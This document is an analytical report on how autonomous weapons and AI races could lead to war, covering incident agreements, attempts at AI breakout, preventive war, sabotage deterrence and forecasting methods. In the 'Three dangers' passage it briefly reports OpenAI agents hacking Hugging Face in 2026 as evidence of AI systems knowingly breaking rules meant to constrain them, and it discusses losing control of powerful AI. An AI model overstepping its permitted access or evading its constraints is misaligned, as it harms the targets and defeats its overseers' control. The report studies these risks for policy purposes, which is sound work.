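An agreement between rivals can reduce the risk of war only by changing one or more steps in the tree. Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. States would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and notify each other in ways that keep an accident from escalating. Warning a rival about a deployment could make misreadings less likely, and a credible explanation after an accident could make a reply less likely.

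Existing naval rules leave a gap that such an agreement could fill. According to Breaking Defense, some rules require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping lookouts on duty at all hours. It reports that others cover only ships and aircraft with crews. Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander, drew up options ranging from an American statement on new norms to extensive talks with China, and explored them in a wargame.

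Horowitz thinks that the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly, and that a version for autonomous weapons would work best in peacetime. A state would still struggle to prove that a software failure was an accident, and states may refuse to share details that could help a rival improve its weapons. The race model gives another reason to be selective about what states exchange. Sharing testing methods and accident reports could make both sides safer, but sharing data on whose weapons are ahead may encourage the side that is behind to cut corners.

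Communication can help leaders stop an exchange after it has started. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in May 2026, and in September the United States announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents. In the invented flash war, leaders could not have used such a channel until the missiles were in the air, but they could have used it after five minutes, when they had to decide whether to continue. If both states have automated and the annual risk of war is 12%, halving the probability that leaders fail to stop the exchanges reduces the annual risk to 6.2%. If the other side answers only half the time, the risk falls only to 9.2%.

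A rival could realistically decline a call during a crisis. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A communication channel also can't prevent an automatic military response.

Keeping armed swarms apart would address that problem directly. At 180 km/h, a 50-kilometre gap gives about 17 minutes of warning, and a rival can check the distance by radar without inspecting software. The gap would give much less warning of fast missiles. Altmann and Sauer discuss limits on contact between swarms, along with a ban on attacking certain targets such as nuclear weapons. They doubt that states with armed swarms would accept either, because the states would lose too much military capability.

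A treaty could change more steps, but it would take longer. After the Geneva review conference of November 2026, the Red Cross repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, according to Anews. Banning unpredictable weapons would reduce misreadings and untested interactions. Banning weapons that target people could make retaliation less likely, if governments react to lost machines as calmly as the players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames did.

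Government experts have until 2028 to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. An analyst estimating the risk from competitive deployment before the end of 2028 should therefore assume that no binding global limit is in force, and count only the agreements that particular rivals have made with each other and use.

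## Judging an attempt at unilateral breakout

A state that attempts a breakout tries to get so far ahead of its rivals that they can no longer resist it, whereas a state in a race tries to keep up with them. Most writers on the subject expect such a lead to come from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, or from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would at least match people at those tasks. No state has gained such a lead, so analysts have to judge the doctrine from arguments about physics, costs and incentives rather than from past incidents.

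### What a decisive lead would have to do

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for what it calls a decisive military advantage. The leader's capabilities must jump suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. Those capabilities must also overcome nuclear deterrence.

A leader could try to prevent nuclear retaliation by destroying a rival's weapons before launch, intercepting them afterwards, or winning so quickly that the rival can't send the launch order. A quick win would probably require disabling the rival's command and communications. The political scientist James Fearon points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that such damage would be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim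 restored communications.

A richer economy and better conventional forces would not be enough for a breakout to succeed. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a much larger economy, yet it cannot safely invade. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear use. The weaker side can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

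A disarming strike therefore has to be almost perfect. If a rival has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, five survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is about 0.6%. Even with a 99% chance per launcher, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. If each launcher that survives the 95% strike fires one warhead, and a missile shield stops nine in ten, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 0.6% to 61%, which still leaves a 39% chance of at least one nuclear explosion on the attacker's territory.

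Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. As the host, Luisa Rodriguez, summarised it, a bid for dominance remains a gamble even if a first strike is 95% effective. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* adds that even a low probability that one weapon survives could deter the attempt.

### Whether AI could find the weapons or stop them

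Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming strikes have been unaffordable rather than physically impossible. By the mid-2030s, he thinks, a state with a large AI lead could design and build the necessary equipment for about a tenth of today's cost:

- Radar satellites could detect the surface wakes of moving submarines in some conditions. Satellites with lasers could find even stationary ones within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them.
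- The same radar satellites could track mobile missile launchers.
- More precise missiles could destroy silos with smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates tens of thousands of deaths instead of millions, which might weaken leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.
- Software flaws found by AI could delay or confuse a rival's warning system. Missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometres in only ten minutes.
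- Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop missiles that survived the strike.

Fearon doubts that any AI could combine such measures reliably, because the strike would take thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse in real conditions. He draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that fusing the data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer, and that decoys make it harder.

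The defender can also change its forces. Submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of a foreign navy, although satellites could still search there. The defender could protect its command systems by strictly separating them from outside networks and printing codes on paper. It could get around a missile shield with hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones, or nuclear devices smuggled in before a war. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile shield can stop.

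Pimpale replies that a state behind in AI could not afford to keep adding such countermeasures. In his example, an interceptor's cost falls from $10 million to $100,000 while the missile it stops still costs $1 million. That is a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. The advantage would then go to whichever side had more money.

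Even a tenfold fall in costs would require savings on physical production. Pimpale uses the accounts of two space-launch companies, which spend 49% to 69% of their money on research, development and administration. If AI made all of that work free and nothing else became cheaper, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. Some of the remaining spending pays for office work and engineering, and he expects larger savings in defence, so costs could fall further. They would fall to a tenth of their current level only if production costs also fell by roughly 70% to 80%.

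The dispute is largely about time. The leader would need years to build factories and launch large numbers of satellites, and rivals could see much of this. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could open "windows of vulnerability" before rivals adapt. SIPRI's expectation that important parts of advanced states' forces would survive applies only to the near term. A successful disarming strike on Russia or China therefore looks unlikely in the next few years, but an estimate for the mid-2030s should have a much wider range. Smaller arsenals are more exposed in both periods.

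A failed bid for a disarming capability could still raise the risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that nuclear powers might move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Leaders would then have less time to recognise a false alarm, and that time mattered a great deal in Barrett and colleagues' model.

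### Three dangers that one number can hide

An estimate of the danger from breakout should separately assess the risks that rivals attack before the lead is complete, that the leader's hastily fielded AI fails, and that a leader who gains the advantage misuses or overestimates it. The event tree covered only wars that start from a misreading, so a preventive attack, which is deliberate, needs a separate branch.

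The second danger, losing control of the AI, grows with the size of the lead. Katzke and Futerman reason that AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous if its owner lost control of it. A decisive lead also requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop controls. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite investigations of OpenAI agents that hacked the software company Hugging Face in 2026 as early evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. The incident shows that this can happen, but the agents were far from superintelligent, so it doesn't show how often such behavior would cause a catastrophe.

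Misuse could happen abroad or at home. The leader might try to overthrow a rival government, or the few people who control the AI might use it for a coup. Miscalculation needs no bad intent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the smallest prize for which a first strike is worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is a loss the attacker bears either way. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 95% chance of success has a positive expected value for any prize worth more than 6.3. At 50%, the prize would have to be worth more than 102. A leader who trusted an untested forecast of 95% might attack for a prize worth 10. If the true chance were 50%, the expected result would be a loss of 46.

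Suppose that a breakout attempt has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe through a rival's attack, 5% through a failure of the AI and 3% through the leader's later conduct, each assuming that the earlier dangers have not already caused one. The total is 1 − 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.97, or 11.5%. Two more years of testing might cut the chance from an AI failure to 2%, but they would also give rivals longer to act, which might raise the chance from an attack to 8%. The total would then be 12.5%, only one percentage point higher, even though the risk from rivals had doubled and the risk from the AI had more than halved. This matters when interpreting the published figure for breakout, which a later section checks.

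### Why a rival might attack first

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. Suppose that a state holds 0.50 of what is in dispute, such as influence over a region, and expects to hold only 0.20 once its rival has better AI. Fighting now preserves its present share, minus the cost of the war, so it pays if:

share now − cost of fighting > expected share later

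If the losses from fighting are 0.15, the state ends up with 0.35, which is more than the 0.20 it would get by waiting. If the losses are 0.40, it ends up with only 0.10, so waiting is better.

A deal could leave both sides better off than the first war. If the rising state let the weaker state keep 0.36 permanently, the weaker state would prefer that to fighting, and the rising state would get 0.64 without a war. But once the rising state had grown stronger, it could break the promise and push the weaker state down to 0.20. Fearon described this commitment problem in a 1995 article on the causes of war. Robert Powell later showed that a large shift in power can make bargaining fail even when both states have complete information, as Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint*.

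The table changes one part of the example at a time. Except in the second row, an ordinary war costs 0.15.

| Situation | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.35 | 0.20 | Fight |
| War costs 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Wait |
| War also carries a 5% chance of nuclear retaliation, which would cost five times what is in dispute | 0.10 | 0.20 | Wait |
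| Attack has only a 40% chance of stopping the rival's programme | 0.17 | 0.20 | Wait |
| Rival has only a 40% chance of gaining the lead | 0.35 | 0.38 | Wait |
| Rival credibly agrees to share a further 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Wait |

The threat of nuclear retaliation is a very effective deterrent in this example, because waiting is better if the chance of retaliation is above 3%. But the threshold depends on how much the state thinks it could lose by waiting. If it values what is in dispute as highly as avoiding a nuclear attack, it would accept a risk of up to 15%. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival might expect to keep an attack limited, for instance by using cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres.

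Uncertainty about the lead can also keep a state from going to war. According to Patell and Guest, an adversary might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. If the adversary gives each of these an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three is 51%. In the example, fighting is the adversary's better option whenever that chance is above 50%. Lowering only the last estimate to 70% brings the chance of all three down to 45%, so partly reassuring the adversary about U.S. intentions may be enough to prevent a war.

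But uncertainty can also mislead a state in the other direction. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides may each expect to win. In the same volume as Fearon, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe. So even a lead that could not have secured victory can provoke an attack.

Governments may also never make this calculation. Mueller thinks China might be content to follow closely behind, steal American research and put it to better use. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI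 were visibly improving itself very quickly, or if a crisis began over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An estimate of the risk based only on governments' current lack of concern would leave out these possibilities.

### The argument for winning the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that democracies must reach superintelligence first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his claim that the resulting advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He thinks a lead of a few months could be enough if AI begins to automate AI research, because the leader's AI would then improve faster than its rivals'.

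Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer its rivals a deal once its victory is certain, rather than conquer China. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept limits on its spread. He hopes this would avoid a last-ditch attack.

This offer runs into the commitment problem because the United States would make it just when its rivals had the least power to enforce it. In the numerical example, a promise to share 0.15 would be just enough to remove the other state's incentive to fight if that state fully believed it. If it thought there was only a 50% chance that the leader would keep its word, the promise would have to be twice as large.

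Another objection is that the lead may not last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Supporters of the race can reply that the gap narrowed before AI could do most AI research, so this is weak evidence about a lead in which each system speeds up work on the next. But theft could still close the gap, as Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project showed.

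Katzke and Futerman also question whether a democracy that won would remain democratic. A company, a project leader or a part of the security services that controlled a decisive weapon would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign armies. Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution to contain such power, but its checks have never had to restrain anyone with so large an advantage, and a secret, hurried project would leave Congress and the courts little time to prepare.

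### Deterring a breakout by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by contrast, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter one another from attempting a breakout. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would respond to any aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI with preventive sabotage, which gives governments less reason to attempt one.

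Sabotage that seldom works can still be tempting if attempting it does the state little harm. In the earlier example, stopping the rival's programme would leave a state better off by 0.30. A cyberattack that leaves it worse off by 0.02 is then worthwhile if the chance of success is more than about 7%. A missile strike that leaves it worse off by 0.15 needs at least a 50% chance.

Analysts disagree about whether sabotage would stop a determined state. Such a state could copy its models, spread its data centres among allies and harden its networks. Pimpale argues that sabotage works only if it comes early, because a state with a large lead will already have trained the critical systems. But that is also when outsiders will find it hardest to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial research.

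The sabotage scheme is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A nuclear attack is obvious, and the victim retaliates after it happens. Under the sabotage scheme, a state must act on an estimate of what a rival's computers may soon be able to do. If it waits for clear proof, it may act too late, and if it acts on weak evidence, it may attack a harmless project. The target could then mistake sabotage of its networks for the start of a wider war. Each act of sabotage adds a new incident to the analyst's event tree.

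Mueller also notes that deterrence by punishment requires the victim to know who attacked. A secret cyberattack may avoid retaliation, though attacks small enough to hide also tend to do less damage. He and two RAND colleagues add that a state losing the race might accept damage to its own AI sector to cripple the leading state's. Sabotage would then slow both programmes without deterring anyone.

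The scheme also depends on leaders holding beliefs that nobody has established they hold. The first premise in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the AI policy institute IAPS, is that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If Chinese leaders do not expect that, they have little reason to make a dangerous threat, and American leaders have little reason to fear one.

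### Whether the race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind racing to superintelligence but argue that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage and governments understand this, rivals have a strong reason to attack before anyone gets it. If spies can steal the research, rivals may keep pace instead, and the leader gains little. A state could avoid both outcomes only if its rivals failed to see what was at stake, if it hid how close it was to success, or if its rivals thought they could win themselves. In the last case, the race would be very close, and there would be no spare time for safety.

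In a series of wargames by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, states that fell behind regularly went to war with the leader, though the rate of war in games does not carry over to real crises.

Their alternative rests on a model in which two states each choose between racing and holding back. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same.

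The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival's restraint before restraint became its own better choice. Above 10, racing would be better no matter what the rival did, which is roughly what advocates of racing believe about an American victory. Katzke and Futerman give 2 because they expect a lone racer to face attack, loss of control and political upheaval. Someone who thinks those dangers are small can reject the number and still accept the logic.

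Mutual restraint also needs verification. Katzke and Futerman think that a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, find civilian and military AI so closely integrated that inspectors would have to examine states' military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman's case is stronger if superintelligence needs enormous data centres, because buildings and power lines are visible in satellite images, and weaker if ordinary commercial centres are enough.

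### Replies from 2026

Patell and Guest look for ways to make the leading state's promises believable, whether or not the race stops. The cost to that state has to depend on what it does once it is ahead. Spending money on a gesture of goodwill would not work well, because a state that planned to attack later would gladly spend the same amount to avoid a war now. The United States could, for example, place assets in escrow that it would lose if it threatened another state's survival and recover if it did not.

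In the earlier example, breaking a promise to share 0.15 would gain the leader 0.15, so the deposit would have to be worth more than that to the leader after it won. This would be difficult to ensure, because a sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial after AI had multiplied the economy. A later government could also have different aims from the one that made the promise. Patell and Guest accept that no single measure would reassure a rival certain of an American breakout and of hostile intent, but they think several together might reassure a rival who was only worried.

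A treaty could instead cap the satellites, interceptors or computing power that a disarming strike would need. Pimpale objects that the leading state would have no incentive to sign, but the preventive-war condition suggests that it sometimes would, because a treaty that removes a rival's reason to attack also protects the leader. The leader lacks this incentive if it expects no attack, or expects to survive one with little damage.

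Based on the politics of late 2026, Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. They see no sign yet that China is bent on racing to superintelligence, while President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An advocate of racing could answer that China may be hiding its intentions. If China is not hiding them, an American attempt at breakout could turn it into a rival in the race to superintelligence.

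## Assigning probabilities to the scenarios

An event tree can estimate the risk of war if rivals race to field autonomous weapons, or if they hold back. To get one figure for the years ahead, an analyst also has to judge how likely the race is. The total adds up the scenarios, each counted according to its weight:

total risk = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *w* is the probability that a scenario comes about and *p* is the risk of war if it does. A careful procedure for the weights has six steps:

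1. Write scenarios that exclude each other and together cover every case.
2. Fix a date, and signs that outsiders could observe, for each scenario.
3. Ask people for their probabilities.
4. Combine the answers.
5. Test how far the total moves when the inputs change.
6. Update the weights when a sign appears, or fails to appear.

### Redefining the four doctrines

The four doctrines fail at step 1 because supervised autonomy and competitive deployment can occur together. They also leave gaps, since no single doctrine would describe a situation in which Russia fields unsupervised strike drones and China fields none.

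Both problems disappear if each scenario describes the major powers' behavior as a whole. The analyst can then ask a fixed series of questions about the United States, China and Russia as of 31 December 2031, and stop at the first yes.

| Question, in order | Scenario if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Has one of them publicly adopted the aim of a decisive military lead through AI, with a state programme to achieve it? | Breakout |
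| Do at least two of them have strike weapons in service that attack with no human able to stop them? | Unsupervised competition |
| Does at least one of them have autonomous strike weapons in service, supervised or not? | Limited strike autonomy |
| Is the answer to all three questions above no? | Defence only |

Every set of answers leads to exactly one row, so the weights must add up to 100%. The definition of breakout leaves out any attack on a rival because, if it required a disarming strike, the risk of war in that scenario would be close to 100% by definition. The drawback is that a secret attempt at breakout would fall into one of the other rows.

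The "defence only" scenario may already be nearly impossible. If the reports about Russia's V2U drone are right and it stays in service, the answer to the third question is yes whatever anyone else does. The weights are only forecasts of how the major powers will behave, so a government could still choose a defensive-only doctrine.

### Signs that outsiders can see

*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) shows how secrecy can distort a forecast. Forecasters chosen for their record on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, estimated the probability that the United States and China would each build neural networks into their nuclear command systems by 2028. The median estimates were 20% for the United States and 15% for China, but these exclude any case that is not credibly reported in public by 2038.

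One forecaster's reasoning shows how such an order can arise. The forecaster gave China a 70% chance of taking the step and the United States 60%, but put the chance of being found out, if it did, at 15% for China and 35% for the United States. The chance of a country both taking the step and being found out is therefore 10.5% for China and 21% for the United States. Anyone who read the published figures as the chance of taking the step would underestimate it and rank the two countries in the wrong order.

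Public events can be hard to classify too. The same forecasters debated at length how to count the deadly clash between Indian and Chinese troops in the Galwan Valley in 2020, because public information did not show exactly where it happened. In August 2025, 17 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median of May 2031 for when a G-20 country would field lethal weapons that need no human in the loop. But Russia, a G-20 member, had reportedly fielded the V2U three months before the question opened. The forecasters may have doubted the report or applied a stricter definition. Anyone who uses the fielding of such weapons as a sign in a scenario has to specify in advance what evidence would count.

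### Ways of obtaining judgements

Structured expert elicitation means asking experts for numbers under fixed rules. Roger Cooke's version weights the experts by how well they do on test questions whose answers the analyst already knows. For each question, an expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. A calibration score measures how plausible the results would be if the expert's ranges were accurate, and an information score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the analyst can exclude anyone whose calibration score is too low.

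Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. Expert A's ranges contain all ten true values, five below A's median estimates and five above. Expert B gives narrower ranges that miss six of the true values, three on each side, and the other four are split evenly around B's median estimates. Cooke's formula gives A a calibration score of 0.55 and B a score of 0.0018. Even if B's information score were three times A's, A would get about 100 times B's weight.

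Weighting experts' estimates by how well they answer test questions rewards performance instead of rank or confidence, but suitable questions are hard to find. An expert who knows how many drones a navy bought last year may have no special insight into whether it would go to war.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) relies more on discussion. Experts research a question and answer it privately, then see the group's anonymous answers and discuss why they differ. Each expert then answers again in private, and the analyst combines these second answers mathematically. The discussion can expose a misread question or a missing fact, but the protocol can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Keeping the second round private reduces the pressure to agree with the most senior person.

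Forecasting tournaments score many people's predictions against what happens, so they can identify those who predict well. The Good Judgment Project did this in a contest run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015 and consistently beat its competitors. But Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* that most of the evidence that such skill lasts comes from questions settled within one to six months. A forecast about doctrines in 2031 covers a much longer period.

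A conditional question supplies *p* directly, because it asks for the chance of war if a particular scenario occurs. The answers can also be checked for consistency. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of nuclear catastrophe and a 5% chance of a conflict between Russia and the United States, and would raise the first figure to 15.5% if the conflict happened. The chance of catastrophe without the conflict must then be about 4.4%, since 0.05 × 15.5 + 0.95 × 4.4 is about 5. People often fail such checks. Williams and colleagues dropped at least one answer from 50 of their 151 participants because it was incoherent or contradicted the participant's written reasons.

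The probability of catastrophe given a doctrine can differ from the doctrine's effect on that probability. States are more likely to field unsupervised weapons when they already expect a war, so forecasters should give a higher risk for that scenario even if the weapons changed nothing. That higher figure is the right one for calculating total risk across the scenarios. But a government choosing a doctrine needs to know how much adopting it would change the risk if relations with its rivals were otherwise the same. Williams and colleagues made this distinction in their surveys by telling participants to count only the causal effects of each policy.

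Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. Metaculus' *Conditional on New START being renewed or replaced by another similar treaty* gave a 3.6% chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States by 2035, based on predictions from only 15 forecasters. If New START is not renewed or replaced, nobody can score that forecast.

### Combining the answers

Suppose that three forecasters put the chance of unsupervised competition at 5%, 20% and 40%. Their average is 21.7%. The main alternative is to convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and take the geometric mean:

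(0.0526 × 0.25 × 0.667)^(1/3) = 0.206

Converting back gives 0.206/1.206, or about 17.1%. The median is 20%.

An advantage of pooling by odds is that the result is the same whether the analyst combines the forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose all three forecasters see a sign that is three times as likely under unsupervised competition as otherwise. Their forecasts rise to 13.6%, 42.9% and 66.7%. The geometric mean of odds gives 38.2% in either order. With the ordinary average, updating first gives 41.1% and averaging first gives 45.3%.

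The method's weakness is its sensitivity to very low forecasts. If the most sceptical forecaster said 0.001% instead of 5%, the pooled figure would fall from 17.1% to 1.2%, while the average would fall only to 20%. A single forecast of zero makes the pooled figure zero, and two of the experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a zero chance of nuclear catastrophe.

Williams and colleagues chose the median because it is simple and extreme answers have little effect on it. But a median can understate a risk when a minority is very worried. The median estimate was 5%, but a quarter of the experts gave 18.5% or more, so the average was at least about 6% and could have been much higher. An analyst who has no reason to think the worried minority is less reliable should report the average as well.

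### Testing and updating the weights

The next table applies the redefined scenarios, using invented numbers. The sign is a public exercise before the end of 2028 in which a major power's strike drones attack targets and no operator can intervene.

| Scenario | Weight | Risk of war by end of 2031 | Chance of the sign | Weight if the sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 5% | 15% | 60% | 8.5% |
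| Unsupervised competition | 35% | 8% | 60% | 59.6% |
| Limited strike autonomy | 55% | 3% | 20% | 31.2% |
| Defence only | 5% | 1% | 5% | 0.7% |

The total risk is 5.25%. Moving ten percentage points of weight from limited strike autonomy to unsupervised competition adds 0.10 × (8% − 3%), which raises the total to 5.75%. Doubling the weight of breakout and reducing the other weights proportionally raises it to 5.8%. Doubling the risk of war under unsupervised competition raises the total to 8.05%. With these numbers, the analyst would learn more from studying how such a competition leads to war than from refining the weights.

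If the sign appears, the analyst multiplies each scenario's weight by the chance of the sign in that scenario, then divides by the sum of the products, which is 35.25%. This raises the total risk to 7.0%. If 2028 ends without such an exercise, the total risk falls to 4.3%. The average of these two figures, weighted by how likely each outcome was, must equal the original 5.25%, so an analyst who expects to raise the estimate whatever happens should raise it now.

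Forecasters can update probabilities quickly. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* reports that the forecasting group Swift produced forecasts on India–Pakistan tensions and the Israel–Iran conflict that could inform decisions within 12 hours.

### What panels have forecast

No large panel appears to have forecast the risk of war under each of the four doctrines. The nearest evidence is a survey that Williams and colleagues ran for the Forecasting Research Institute between March and August 2024. They surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The main question was how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimates were 5% for the experts, 1% for the superforecasters and 10% for the public.

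They also asked how each earlier event would change the forecast of catastrophe. A conflict here is one that causes more than 500 deaths in a calendar year, half the usual threshold for a war.

| Event by 2030 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Effect on forecast of catastrophe (experts; superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between Russia and the US | 5% | 1.8% | × 3.1; × 2.8 |
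| Conflict between Russia and another NATO state | 10% | 5.5% | × 3; × 1.9 |
| Conflict between China and the US | 10% | 6% | × 1.8; × 2 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 19% | × 2.3; × 1.9 |
| Conflict between India and Pakistan | 20% | 6.5% | × 1.4; × 1 |
| Nuclear detonation after a mistaken belief of being under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% | × 3; × 3 |

The two groups differ fivefold on the chance of catastrophe but agree fairly closely on how much a war between Russia and the United States would multiply it. This is some reason to trust the ratios more than the probabilities themselves. Even so, the middle half of the experts' ratios for that war ranged from 1.5 to 11.8.

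One policy in the survey would have the five nuclear powers recognised by treaty jointly assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and suspend the high-risk uses. The median expert thought this would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. The median participant would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, although easier detection is central to the argument that AI could threaten second-strike forces. The participants may have doubted that detection would become good enough to matter.

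The later article described in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* reports the same medians from the same two-part survey, so it should not count as a second confirmation. The survey's participants came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, with a sizeable group from South Asia but very few from East Asia or Eastern Europe.

In 2022, Wehsener and colleagues' forecasters gave a 19% chance of an air or sea incident between the United States and China that causes military casualties before 2028. They mentioned the growing use of drones as a reason for a lower figure. An analyst should check for a newer forecast before using this one.

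A poll that asks whether people expect an event measures how many of them expect it, not how probable they think it is. Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) reports that 40% of the strategists and foresight experts it surveyed foresee another world war within ten years. If every respondent put the chance at 45%, and answered yes only to what seemed more likely than not, that share would be zero; if every respondent put it at 55%, it would be 100%. IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036* reports that 78% in the same survey expected no use of nuclear weapons in a conflict over the period, and that nearly half the respondents were American.

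### The Founders Pledge report

*Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl 2022), which Christian Ruhl wrote for the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, covers almost exactly the subject of this report. Its executive summary, Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" that could worsen several existing dangers, including war between great powers and nuclear war. It attributes this to faster decisions, automation bias, greater complexity and military competition. Ruhl recommends that donors fund research on these risks and confidence-building measures between the main military powers, and considers a formal ban less achievable.

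The summary gives reasons but assigns no probabilities to the pathways or to different doctrines. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, a look back four years later, mentions two figures that the report took from others: Anthony Aguirre's estimate of the cost of killing with drones and a Metaculus forecast of an assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025. The forecast resolved as "no". Metaculus' *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*, which appears to be the same question, shows 38% from 124 forecasters at its close. The outcome does not show that 38% was wrong, because events with that probability fail to happen 62% of the time. The look back also quotes a newer Metaculus forecast of a 75% chance that such weapons kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035.

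Ruhl's report can help an analyst decide which steps to include in an event tree, but it doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

### The case against such probabilities

No forecaster has a track record of predicting nuclear war. Even peace until 2045 would do little to show whether the experts or the superforecasters were right, since it is only 1.04 times as likely (0.99/0.95) under the superforecasters' 1% risk as under the experts' 5%. Williams and colleagues partly address this by also asking participants to predict what the median expert would say. Other studies have found that this method can produce forecasts as accurate as those scored against real events, but it can't reveal an error that the experts share.

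Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives the best evidence of how widely estimates differ. In three workshops in 2024, 36 experts and skilled forecasters estimated the probability of each step from a hypothetical crisis with 25 deaths to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis involving China, their estimates for the whole sequence differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, the average wait for such an attack would be about 11 seconds by one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

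The smallest figures probably mean "never". But differences that look modest at each step also become enormous when the probabilities are multiplied. A participant who gives each of five steps a 10% chance arrives at one in 100,000, while one who gives each a 1% chance arrives at one in ten billion. The organisers had hoped to learn whether crises with North Korea, Russia or China were the most dangerous, but no comparison came close to statistical significance. A panel asked to rank four doctrines might well fail to distinguish between them too.

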